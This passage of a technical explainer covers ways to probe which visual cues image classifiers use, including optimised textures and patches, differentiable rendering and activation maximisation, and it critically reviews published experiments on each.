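The same researchers tried to fix this in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026). They point out that masking cannot distinguish "snake body" from "scaly texture", because both phrases refer to nearly the same pixels. Their method, FaithTrace, instead shifts the network's internal features slightly in the direction of a phrase and measures the change in the class's logit. On ResNet-50, shifting the features towards TEXTER's top phrase lowered the logit in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for FaithTrace's. FaithTrace chooses its phrases by this same measure, so it was bound to do well. A phrase from either method is most useful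 as a suggestion for what to alter in the picture.

### A protocol for one object class

To find out which cues make a car recognisable to a particular classifier, an experimenter can render it in a few hundred scenes and make altered copies of each picture. One copy is grey, one is smoothed with a bilateral filter, and two are cut into tiles and shuffled, one on a coarse grid and one on a fine grid. The alterations should affect only the car, and the rendering program can supply a mask of the car's pixels. Shuffling moves some background with the car, so a plain background is best for that test.

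The next step is to check that each alteration changes only the feature it targets. Smoothing should remove much of the fine variation in brightness but leave the edges where they were, and greying should leave both the brightness variation and the edges unchanged. The smoothing filter also has to suit the car's size in the picture. A filter that averages over 12 pixels removes only fine detail from a car 200 pixels wide but may erase the wheels of one 40 pixels wide. It helps to apply each alteration at several strengths and to repeat the test with a second method, such as Gaussian blur for texture or rotated tiles for shape. For the shuffled pictures, a copy with the tile borders added but the tiles left in place serves as a control.

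Then the experimenter compares margins scene by scene. The averages might look like this:

| Pictures of the car | Average margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0 | |
| Grey | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Smoothed | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Tile borders only | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shuffled, 6-by-6 grid | −0.8 | 3.8 |

The margin stays well above zero in the grey and smoothed pictures, so accuracy might hardly change, but the fall in margin shows that colour and texture both contribute. Shuffling lowers the margin by 2.8 more than the borders alone do, so local shape matters most for this car at these strengths.

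Suppressing one cue may barely reduce accuracy even if that cue is useful to the classifier, because shape and texture can stand in for each other. Suppressing two cues at once shows what the classifier can do with the third alone. When Burgert and colleagues did this on sets of everyday photographs, their networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

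Researchers can also limit the same alterations to the region that a saliency map highlights. If greying the front wheel leaves the margin unchanged but smoothing away the spokes lowers the margin, the classifier was using the spokes and not the wheel's colour.

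## Optimising a surface so that a classifier recognises it better

Smoothing away a wheel's spokes shows how much worse a classifier does without them, but removing features can't reveal which ones a plain car lacks. To find those, an experimenter can have a program search for a surface that the classifier recognises better. The program renders the object, measures the classifier's error, and shifts the surface colours slightly in the direction that reduces it.

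### The procedure

The program needs a mesh, a texture map for it, and a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. It then works through these steps:

1. Draw a set of random scenes, each with its own camera position, lighting and background.
2. Render the object with its current texture map in each scene.
3. Run the classifier on the pictures and compute its loss, a number that is high when the correct class has a low probability.
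4. Back-propagate the loss through the classifier to the pixels, and through the renderer to the texture map. Average the gradients over the scenes.
5. Move each value in the texture map a small step against its average gradient.
6. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, because the surface can't be darker than black or brighter than white.
7. Repeat from step 1 with new scenes until the loss stops falling.

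Salman and colleagues start from a 200 by 200 pixel map of random colours and use ImageNet photographs as backgrounds. Starting from the car's current paint makes more sense when explaining why a classifier misses a particular car, because the result then shows what had to change for the classifier to recognise it.

Let $R(T, \theta)$ be the picture of the object with texture map $T$ in scene $\theta$, and let $D$ be the distribution of scenes. The search minimises the expected loss over scenes:

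$$T^* = \arg\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\Big[-\ln p_c\big(R(T,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The expression in the brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are also trained to minimise. The loss is 4.6 when the confidence in the correct class is 0.01, 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, and 0.03 at 0.97.

The logarithm keeps the gradient large when the classifier misses an object badly. With only two classes, the gradient of the confidence is the margin's gradient times $p_c(1-p_c)$, as shown earlier, so it nearly vanishes when the confidence is close to 0. The gradient of the loss is the margin's gradient times $-(1-p_c)$. At a confidence of 0.01, the size of this factor is 0.99 instead of 0.0099. At a confidence of 0.99, it is 0.01, so the scenes in which the classifier still fails have the most influence on the search.

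A low expected loss doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose the classifier's confidence in the correct class is 0.99 for one surface in nine scenes out of ten and 0.00001 in the tenth, giving an average loss of 1.16. For a second surface, the confidence is 0.4 in every scene, with the remaining 0.6 going to a single wrong class, so the average loss is 0.92. The search would select the second surface because its loss is lower, even though the classifier never recognises it and recognises the first 90% of the time. The loss is therefore useful for guiding the search, but accuracy and margin in new scenes are better for judging the result.

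Without the average over scenes, the search could settle on a pattern that works from only one camera position. Athalye and colleagues introduced this kind of averaging, called "expectation over transformation", in 2018 to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. In practice, a program averages over a small sample of scenes at each step. Pestana and colleagues used batches of 15 renderings to design their patches.

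### One step by hand

For example, a point on a car door might have a grey value of 0.40 and appear in two views. In the first, the door faces the light and the shading is 0.9, so the pixel value is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. In the second, the door is in shadow and the shading is 0.3, so the pixel value is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12.

Back-propagation through the classifier gives the gradient of the loss at each pixel. Say it is −0.5 in the first view and +0.2 in the second, so the classifier would do better with a brighter pixel in the first view and a darker one in the second. The chain rule multiplies each gradient by the shading, because a change in the paint changes the pixel by only that fraction:

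$$\bar g = \frac{0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times 0.2}{2} = \frac{-0.45 + 0.06}{2} = -0.195.$$

A descent step of size 0.1 then gives

$$0.40 - 0.1 \times (-0.195) = 0.4195.$$

The paint becomes slightly brighter, which helps in the first view and does a little harm in the second. The program repeats this calculation separately for red, green and blue at every point on the surface.

Algorithm 2 in the paper by Pestana and colleagues adds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss instead of subtracting it, and so does their algorithm for masks and patches. Adding it would change the value to 0.3805 and lower the classifier's confidence. Their results show large gains in confidence, so the plus sign is probably a misprint, or their program used the negative of the loss. An implementation with an ordinary cross-entropy loss should subtract the gradient.

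Salman and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient when they subtract. In the example, this moves the paint by the full 0.1, to 0.50, and it would do the same if the gradient were −0.001. Points with weak effects therefore change as quickly as points with strong ones. This helps the optimiser, but it makes the size of a colour change in the finished texture a poor measure of how much that point matters.

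### Exact and approximate rendering gradients

Step 4 requires a renderer that gradients can pass through. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) divides the rendering of a mesh into two operations: finding the triangle that is visible at each pixel, and computing the pixel's colour from that triangle's material and the light. The colour computation has exact derivatives, but finding the visible triangle doesn't, because the result jumps from one triangle to another.

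A pixel's colour jumps when a triangle's edge crosses it, which makes an object's shape hard to optimise. If a white triangle lies in front of a black one, moving its edge slightly leaves a pixel inside it white, so the derivative of the pixel's colour is zero, even though moving the edge further would turn the pixel black. Some renderers draw the ordinary picture and substitute an approximate gradient. Others change the picture itself. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) lets every triangle contribute to a pixel with a certain probability, which blurs the edges and makes the whole computation differentiable.

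Repainting avoids most of this difficulty. The mesh and the camera stay fixed during a step, so the same triangles are visible before and after it. With a simple lighting model, the gradient with respect to the surface colours is then exact.

More realistic rendering makes the optimisation harder still, because it simulates light bouncing between surfaces. Red paint on a bonnet can tint the windscreen, so a point on the bonnet can affect pixels that don't show it. Path tracers simulate these bounces by following random light paths, so their gradients are noisy unless they follow many paths.

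Salman and colleagues give the classifier a realistic picture but use a simpler gradient to optimise the texture. They render the object twice, once normally and once with a texture map that stores coordinates in place of colours, so each pixel in the second picture identifies the point of the map it shows. The classifier receives the normal picture. The backward pass ignores lighting and sends each pixel's gradient straight to the matching point of the map, as if the pixel were an exact copy of that point.

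In the worked example, this shortcut replaces both shading values with 1. The mean gradient becomes −0.15, and a step of 0.1 gives 0.415, close to the 0.4195 from the exact gradient. But with pixel gradients of −0.3 and +0.5, the exact mean is (−0.27 + 0.15)/2 = −0.06, while the shortcut gives +0.10. The shortcut would darken a point that should become brighter, because it gives the view in shadow as much weight as the well-lit one.

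The textures that Salman and colleagues made this way still improved recognition, so the approximation was good enough for designing textures. Someone who wants to use the gradients themselves as an explanation has more reason to compute them exactly.

### Full texture, masked texture or patch

The search can adjust the whole surface or only part of it. To restrict it, the program multiplies the gradient by a mask $M$ that is 1 where the paint may change and 0 elsewhere:

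$$T \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(T - \alpha\, M \odot \bar g,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Optimising a full texture lets the search change any part of the surface, including windows and lights, so it is the natural choice for exploring which features a plain model lacks. A masked texture keeps some parts unchanged, as when Pestana and colleagues excluded the windows, lights and tyres of their plain car. After only ten steps, the change to the bodywork was hard to see, yet each classifier gave the correct class a confidence of 0.99 in all three views of the car optimised for that classifier.

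A patch covers a small area, such as a square on the door. Pestana and colleagues describe it as something to add to an existing object, while a full texture would be part of the design from the start. Salman and colleagues also make patches without a 3D model. Their program pastes the patch onto labelled photographs of the class at a random position, size and angle, and adjusts it to lower the classifier's loss. The patch may land beside the object, because the photographs don't come with outlines of it.

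How the program stores colours also limits what it can paint. Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri (2026), in *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing*, explain that if it stores one colour per mesh corner, the detail depends on how close together the corners are. If the mesh of a flat car door has only four corners, the search can paint a smooth gradient on it but no handle. A texture map avoids this limit because its resolution doesn't depend on the mesh.

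### Gains on photographs, simulated objects and printed patches

Salman and colleagues first tested patches on ImageNet's validation photographs. They made one patch for each class and pasted it onto the photographs of that class. A patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3%. This has to be a relative gain, because the network, according to the paper, is a ResNet-50, which starts at about 76%. Accuracy with the patch would then be about 96%.

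They then damaged the patched photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. A patch of the same size raised average accuracy by 31.7 percentage points, although neither the patch nor the network had been prepared for this damage.

The researchers compared the optimised patches with several simpler ones. QR codes read by a separate program did much worse on damaged pictures, as did fixed patches of random noise, even with a new classifier trained to use them. The researchers also pasted in a training photograph of the correct class. The photograph with the lowest loss worked better than a randomly chosen one, so a patch works partly by adding another good example of the class.

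These benchmark results don't show that the objects themselves became easier to recognise. Every photograph of a tiger received the tiger patch, so a network could classify the photograph correctly from the patch alone.

The simulated objects are closer to the case of the car. Salman and colleagues optimised full textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, then placed each object in a simulated city. They photographed it from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations, in clear and bad weather. The classifier consistently did better with the optimised texture than with the original. Salman and colleagues describe the warplane's new surface as looking like paint splattered in eight colours. The classifier did worse on a plain white warplane than on the original black and grey one, so the improvement didn't come from making the warplane lighter.

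The method also works for tasks other than classification. In the same simulator, a drone used a network to estimate its position relative to a landing pad. The drone landed faster and more reliably when the pad's surface was optimised for that network.

Finally, the researchers printed four of their patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to real objects. They photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without the patch, and ran a ResNet-18 on the pictures. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

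| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car ("racer") | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Coffeepot | 7 of 18 (39%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 (67%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

Across the four objects, correct classifications rose from 27 to 48 out of 72. The racing car accounts for about half of the gain, and the warplane for three photographs. All four objects improved, which is encouraging because the search had used neither these objects nor a printer. But the comparison was with bare objects, not with objects carrying some other sticker.

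### Patches designed in two and three dimensions

Pestana and colleagues tested whether it helps to design a patch on the 3D object itself. They made conventional patches from ordinary photographs, and 3D patches by rendering the object from many angles under changing light. They put both kinds on five 3D models and recorded the confidence of DenseNet121, a convolutional network, in three views. The table shows how many views the network classified correctly and, in brackets, its confidence in the correct class in those views.

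| Object | No patch | 2D patch | 3D patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 3 of 3 (0.55 to 0.88) | 3 of 3 (0.57 to 0.89) | 3 of 3 (0.88 to 0.95) |
| Traffic sign | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (0.70 to 0.83) |
| Car | 1 of 3 (0.65) | 1 of 3 (0.73) | 3 of 3 (0.71 to 0.97) |
| Aircraft carrier | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 (0.67 to 0.84) |
| Tram | 3 of 3 (0.39 to 0.60) | 3 of 3 (0.42 to 0.76) | 3 of 3 (0.54 to 0.95) |

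Without a patch, the network classified 7 of the 15 views correctly. The 2D patches corrected none of the eight errors, while the 3D patches corrected all of them.

Pestana and colleagues attribute the difference to lighting and viewpoint, which 2D patches don't take into account. That probably explains some of it, but the 3D patches also had the advantage of being made for one particular 3D model in the renderer that produced the test pictures, while the 2D patches came from photographs of other objects. A fairer test would optimise the 3D patch on several cars and try it on another. Salman and colleagues' printed patches were also 2D, and they helped on real objects.

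### Changing every pixel

A surface can change only part of a picture, and the same paint has to work in every scene. To see how much these restrictions cost, it helps to look at what happens without them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, adjusted every pixel of a single photograph to make a network recognise it. Starting from the original photograph $x_0$, each of $N$ steps computes

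$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_n)\big),$$

and then clips the result so that no pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the change is too small to notice. It was enough to raise the accuracy of three convolutional networks on ImageNet's validation photographs from between 72% and 76% to 100%, with an average confidence of 1.000. So for every photograph that these networks had got wrong, a nearly invisible correction existed.

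Allowing much larger changes made the photographs unrecognisable to people but still raised accuracy, to 78% for VGG16, 88% for ResNet-50 and 92% for MobileNetV2.

Pestana and colleagues had tried a similar procedure on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with less consistent results. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 89.8% for VGG16 but fell from 80.3% to 77.6% for ShuffleNetV2, so success also depends on the details of the search.

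Finding one change that helps many pictures is much harder. Kim and colleagues explain that an attack only has to move each picture out of its correct class and into almost any other, while a helpful change has to move all the pictures into their correct classes at once. They made such changes easier to find by training networks on specially altered pictures, but that doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing network.

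A surface for one object is an easier case than theirs, because every picture has the same correct class. But different views can still require opposite changes to the surface. In the worked example, brighter paint would have improved recognition from one view and darker paint from the other, so the step could help only one of them.

### Patches for object detectors

Si, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to object detectors in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*. Detectors draw a box around each object as well as naming it, so the paper's loss also penalises badly placed boxes. The researchers scale each patch to the object, cover at most a quarter of the object's box, and use the sign of the gradient, as Salman and colleagues do.

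Their experiments show how much the choice of scenes matters. They tested patches on photographs with simulated frost, using the detector Faster R-CNN and seven kinds of object. Patches designed on frosty photographs raised average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 14.0 to 22.0, while patches designed on clear ones raised it from 14.3 to 17.8. So if a car has to be recognisable in fog, it is better to include foggy scenes when designing its surface.

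The researchers also printed patches, filmed real objects with and without them, and added simulated frost to the frames. Accuracy rose by an average of 30%. In one setting, detection of a bottle rose from 15.7% to 73.7%. In clear frames, the detector often found the object every time without a patch, so a patch could not improve detection. In one of these cases, a patch on a cup reduced detection from 100% to 89.5%.

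All of these gains are for convolutional networks, so they don't show how much an optimised surface would help a current vision transformer, which may fail on fewer objects to begin with.

### "Unadversarial" and "assistive"

The terms used here come from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network fail. An attacker changes the picture to raise the network's loss. Salman and colleagues reverse the sign to lower the loss, so they call the result an "unadversarial example". Pestana and colleagues coined "assistive signal" for any change to an input that raises a classifier's confidence in the correct class, and "deceptive signal" for its opposite.

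Salman and colleagues published their technique in December 2020, five months before Pestana and colleagues presented theirs as the first of its kind. The two methods for surfaces are essentially the same, differing mainly in the rendering gradient, the use of signs, and the masks for parts of the object.

Neither name describes how the surface works. An "unadversarial" pattern may still contain the strange features found in adversarial examples, because the same kind of search produces both.

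### The gradient as a saliency map on the surface

The search computes something useful before it changes any paint. At the first step, every point on the surface already has a gradient, which indicates whether brighter or darker paint there would help and how strongly. Drawn on the object, these numbers form a saliency map. For a point $u$ on the surface and $N$ scenes, the version for the margin is

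$$A(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial m_c(\theta_i)}{\partial T(u)}.$$

The margin is a better choice than the loss here, because the loss gradient fades in scenes where the classifier is already confident.

An advantage of this map over an ordinary saliency map is that it can summarise hundreds of scenes, because points on the mesh, unlike pixels, mark the same part of the object across views.

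It also needs some care in reading:

- Opposite effects can cancel. If brighter paint raises the margin by 0.45 per unit in one view and lowers it by 0.45 in another, the average is 0, the same as for a point that never matters. Displaying the spread across scenes next to the average reveals such points.
- A point in the texture map that covers more of the picture collects gradient from more pixels. Flattening a curved surface into a map stretches some areas more than others, so one map point may cover twice as much bodywork as another and look twice as important. Dividing by the area it covers corrects for this.
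- Points that are hidden or completely dark in every sampled scene get 0, whatever the classifier would do if it could see them.

Like any plain gradient, the map shows only the effect of small changes and can miss saturated features. Optimisation recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow changes in the classifier's response that the first gradient misses. But the later gradients describe the repainted car rather than the original.

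### Differentiable rendering as a probe

Beresna and Fiume (2026), in *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, treat such gradients as the result instead of passing them to an optimiser. They render a room with a path tracer that follows light for up to six bounces, compute one number from the image (average brightness, a measure of glare or a classifier's logit), and back-propagate it to the room's materials. They then colour each object by the size of its gradient.

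In one test, a gradient map for a picture of a dining room with a chrome wall indicated that the wall's material affected a ResNet-50's logit for "folding chair". An ordinary saliency map could highlight the same pixels, but it couldn't separate the effect of the wall's material from the effect of what the wall reflects. Beresna and Fiume conclude that the network relies on reflected features to recognise the objects. The gradient supports only the weaker claim that a slight change to the chrome would change the logit. Rendering the room with a matt wall and comparing the margins would test their conclusion more directly.

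They checked their gradients for glare and brightness by changing each of the highest-ranked materials slightly and measuring the effect. For glare in a kitchen, the measured effects followed the predicted order exactly. For brightness in a living room, the predicted order was less reliable among materials with weaker effects, which were close to the renderer's noise. They did not run this check for the classifier. Their method also gives each uniform material a single value, so it can show that a car's paint matters but not where on the car. They leave texture maps to future work.

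*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) changes an object's shape and leaves its surface plain, rather than repainting the surface of a fixed shape. It uses a network that predicts how neurons in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, respond to pictures. The program starts with a mesh in the form of a sheet or a sphere and moves its vertices until a chosen model neuron responds strongly. Extra terms in the loss keep the mesh smooth and stop its triangles from collapsing.

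The researchers could then turn the finished shape or move the light while keeping everything else the same. One model neuron tolerated moderate rotations but responded strongly only when the light came from near the front, slightly above and to the right. Its preferred curve was visible under almost every light, so the curve alone wasn't enough to produce a strong response. The optimised shapes produced weaker responses than pictures with freely optimised pixels, and Elumalai and colleagues suggest this was because the shapes lacked surface texture. The same method could show how far shape alone can make a plain car recognisable if it used a classifier's margin instead of the neuron's response.

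A third approach is to search for metamers, scenes that differ physically but produce matching activations in a network. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) starts with an object made of, say, brushed metal and records the network's activations for views from four sides. It then gives the object a different material and adjusts properties such as colour and roughness until the activations match. If two materials are metamers for a classifier, replacing one with the other won't change how well it recognises the object.

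The researchers tried four materials on six networks, including the vision transformers DINOv2 and CLIP. By their criterion, 20 of the 24 combinations produced a metamer. The search succeeded with all four materials for DINOv2 and with three for CLIP, so gradients from a transformer, like those from a convolutional network, can guide the search for a surface.

The criterion is weaker than the word "metamer" suggests. For each network and material, the researchers first matched the pictures pixel by pixel and measured how similar the activations were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Later results counted as metamers if they reached this threshold. VGG passed on a translucent material with a similarity of only 0.635 because its threshold was 0.600, while ResNet-50 narrowly failed on another material with 0.993. Someone who wants to know whether two paints make a car equally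 recognisable should therefore render both in the same scenes and compare the margins.

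## Reading an optimised texture as an explanation

Pestana and colleagues use their optimised textures both to raise a classifier's confidence and to explain what it recognises. They report that when the search can repaint a whole object, it often produces patterns that people can name. They call these patterns "robust designs" and suggest that car makers could learn from them what makes a car recognisable to a network.

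The door handle on the plain car is one example. Another is a jeep whose 3D model had round front lights and very narrow grilles, but whose optimised texture showed rectangular lights and a different grille. A third is a traffic light, whose body can be grey, yellow or black depending on the country. Textures made for several ImageNet networks tended to be black, which Pestana and colleagues take as a hint about the photographs in the training set.

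Counting the colours of the traffic lights in ImageNet would test that idea, but the paper gives no count. For the jeep, the researchers found photographs outside ImageNet of other jeeps with similar lights and grilles. This is weak support, because there are many kinds of jeep, and a search for jeeps with round lights would presumably have found some too.

### Why full textures look meaningful and masked ones look like noise

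Full textures were smooth, with recognisable parts. Masked textures, which left the windows, lights and tyres unchanged, looked patchy. Pestana and colleagues suggest that a full search removes the car's original surface, so it has to restore the features that make it recognisable as a car. A masked search keeps the original windows and tyres, so it can produce other patterns, which look like the noise in adversarial examples.

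If that is right, the painted features depend on what the object already has. A texture then shows what this particular 3D model lacked under these restrictions, not which features matter most to the classifier. The car's outline may matter more than anything on its surface, but the search will never paint it because the mesh already supplies it.

Each network recognised the plain car with the barely visible ten-step masked texture, so the classifiers did not need a visible door handle, at least while the car still had its windows and tyres. This is a reason for caution about reading the door handle as an explanation.

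The full and masked textures differed in their optimisation settings as well as in the mask. The full texture took 50 steps at a strength of 0.01. One masked texture took 10 steps at the same strength, and the other took 50 steps at a strength of 0.1. Some of the noise in the second masked texture may simply come from its strength being ten times as high.

### Are the patterns universal?

Pestana and colleagues conclude that the patterns in full textures are universal, because the textures transfer to other networks. They made a texture of each kind for each of four networks and tested it on the other three in three views of the car, which gives 36 tests for each kind. The table counts the correct classifications in their published results. The first column counts each view of the original car three times so that the columns are comparable.

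| Network tested | Original car | Full texture | Masked, 10 steps | Masked, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DenseNet121 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| InceptionV3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All four | 6 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 13 of 36 | 3 of 36 |

The full textures transfer to some extent. On the three networks that never recognised the original car, they produced 13 correct answers out of 27. "Universal" is much too strong a word for a pattern that fails in more than half of the tests. VGG16 recognised the car in one of nine tests. InceptionV3 did worse with other networks' textures than with the original surface. In the view where its confidence had been 0.87, the three textures lowered it to 0.84, 0.60 and 0.14.

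Pestana and colleagues also say that the ten-step masked textures transfer well. But nine of their 13 successes were on InceptionV3, which already recognised the car in two views out of three. On the other networks, they succeeded 4 times out of 27.

The InceptionV3 result shows that a change people can hardly see can help a network that was not used to make it. A pattern can therefore transfer without being readable, so transfer is poor evidence that the readable part of a full texture is what helps the network.

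All of these tests use a single car mesh and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They also lack a control. The original car was so plain that a random texture, or a few hand-painted lines, might also have made it more recognisable.

### From a higher confidence to a feature in use

Suppose a new texture raises a network's confidence in "jeep", and the texture shows rectangular headlights. Concluding that the network recognises ordinary jeeps by rectangular headlights requires three assumptions: that the rectangles caused the rise, not something else in the texture; that the network responds the same way to real rectangular headlights; and that it relies on them in photographs that contain plenty of other evidence. The optimisation tests none of these.

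The texture may work by adding a second picture of the class to the scene, as the patches of Salman and colleagues partly do. If so, a jeep texture might also make the classifier label a box as a "jeep". This is easy to test by wrapping the texture around a box similar in size to the jeep. If the box gets a high margin for "jeep", the texture supplies evidence of its own, regardless of what the real jeep lacked.

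The effective part of the texture may also be something that people cannot read. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain many such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. Let $y$ be 1 for cars and −1 for trucks. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

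$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

For example, imagine that photographs of cars contain a faint stripe pattern with a strength of 0.01, and photographs of trucks contain its negative. The stripes identify the class perfectly, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can reverse them. A contrast of 0.5 between tyre and bodywork would survive the same attack almost unchanged. A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer the tyre. (The word "robust" in "robust designs" has no such definition. Pestana and colleagues use it for patterns that people can see and name.)

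To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each small photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered photographs look ordinary but have the wrong labels. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by chance.

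A little of that accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the alterations. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which the true class determined the wrong label, for example by labelling every dog as a cat. Relying on visible features would then lead to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

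Patterns transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs learn similar unreadable features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled photographs, and the architectures that learned more from them were more often fooled by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges this account directly, and other later papers refine it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are small patterns that occur together with visible ones, which would make them more interpretable than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An optimised texture could contain any of these next to a readable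 headlight. Retraining the network should remove the bugs, but the unreadable predictive patterns would probably remain.

### Images made to excite a network

The method most similar to texture optimisation is activation maximisation, which has been tested for longer. It starts from random noise and adjusts a whole image, rather than the surface of an object, until part of the network responds strongly. That part can be a class logit or an internal unit, usually one channel of a convolutional layer.

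If a program adjusts the pixels directly, the result is mostly noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components in very fine patterns. They describe the usual remedy. The program represents the picture as a sum of waves, with a list of coefficients $z$, and shifts, scales or rotates the picture at random before every step:

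$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,S_c\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into a picture, $\tau$ is the random transformation and $\eta$ is the step size. After 1,000 steps, the picture for the "ladybug" logit shows red-and-black spots, and the picture for the "monarch butterfly" logit shows orange-and-black wings. MobileNet, a small convolutional network, produces clusters of repeated ladybugs, while a vision transformer produces more diffuse pictures.

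An optimised texture is readable partly because of the method used to make it. Rewriting a picture as waves, which Zhu and Cangelosi credit with suppressing fine noise, has no effect under plain gradient steps unless the program also favours coarse waves over fine ones. Someone has to choose how strongly it does so. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed restrictions may introduce outside biases. Ilyas and colleagues go further and argue that they hide features the network uses.

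A texture search also has restrictions of this kind, even if nobody added them to make the result readable. The texture has to work from many angles and distances, which probably suppresses very fine patterns much as random shifts do. A smooth, meaningful texture may therefore reflect the range of camera positions as much as it reflects the classifier.

The starting point also matters. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area that responds to faces, every run produced something like a face, but the run with the strongest response did not give the clearest one. The paper recommends choosing the representative picture by eye. This is reasonable for an illustration but risky for evidence, because people tend to choose the picture that looks as they expected.

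### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks for which activation maximisation gives completely wrong results. In one of them, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. A small added circuit uses its own classifier to distinguish photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy, then passes on the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for synthetic pictures. Applying this manipulation to the whole last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

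Their second method does not need such a classifier. They added a term to each unit's output that is zero for every response a natural picture can cause and dominates the output above that level. Optimising an image for each of the 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer then gave nearly the same picture, but the network's accuracy did not change.

There is no suggestion that Pestana and colleagues used such tricks, but even an ordinary network might treat synthetic pictures differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1. They made a picture for each class logit and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through roughly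 the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

An optimised texture may well do better on this check because it sits on a realistic mesh in front of a real background. An experimenter can run the check on renderings of the painted jeep and photographs of jeeps, with the unpainted jeep for comparison.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even a perfect search would not reveal most of a unit's behaviour. Suppose two units both give their highest response, 1, to rectangular headlights and 0 to a blank wall. One responds to round headlights with 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Activation maximisation gives the same pictures for both, so the pictures don't show how either unit responds to round headlights. If the unit can be an arbitrary neural network, no rule for reading the pictures guarantees a smaller error than always guessing 0.5, which is wrong by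 at most 0.5. Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this is a worst-case result. The researchers recommend using such pictures to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### How much people learn from synthetic pictures

Several experiments have measured whether synthetic pictures help people predict a network's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference pictures for a unit of Inception-V1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with ordinary photographs that strongly excited the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing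 units known for their clear pictures made little difference.

When people saw only one reference picture, their accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph. A single picture of a painted jeep also gives the viewer only one example.

Synthetic pictures had no clear advantage over photographs in helping people judge what causes a unit to respond. They might have been expected to do better on this question than in a test about photographs, which could unfairly favour photographs, because a synthetic picture should be better at isolating causes, for example at separating a dog's eye from the rest of its face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering one of two places in a photograph with a square and asking people which version would excite the unit more.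 People scored 60% without references, about 67% with synthetic ones and between 66% and 67% with other kinds, including photographs.

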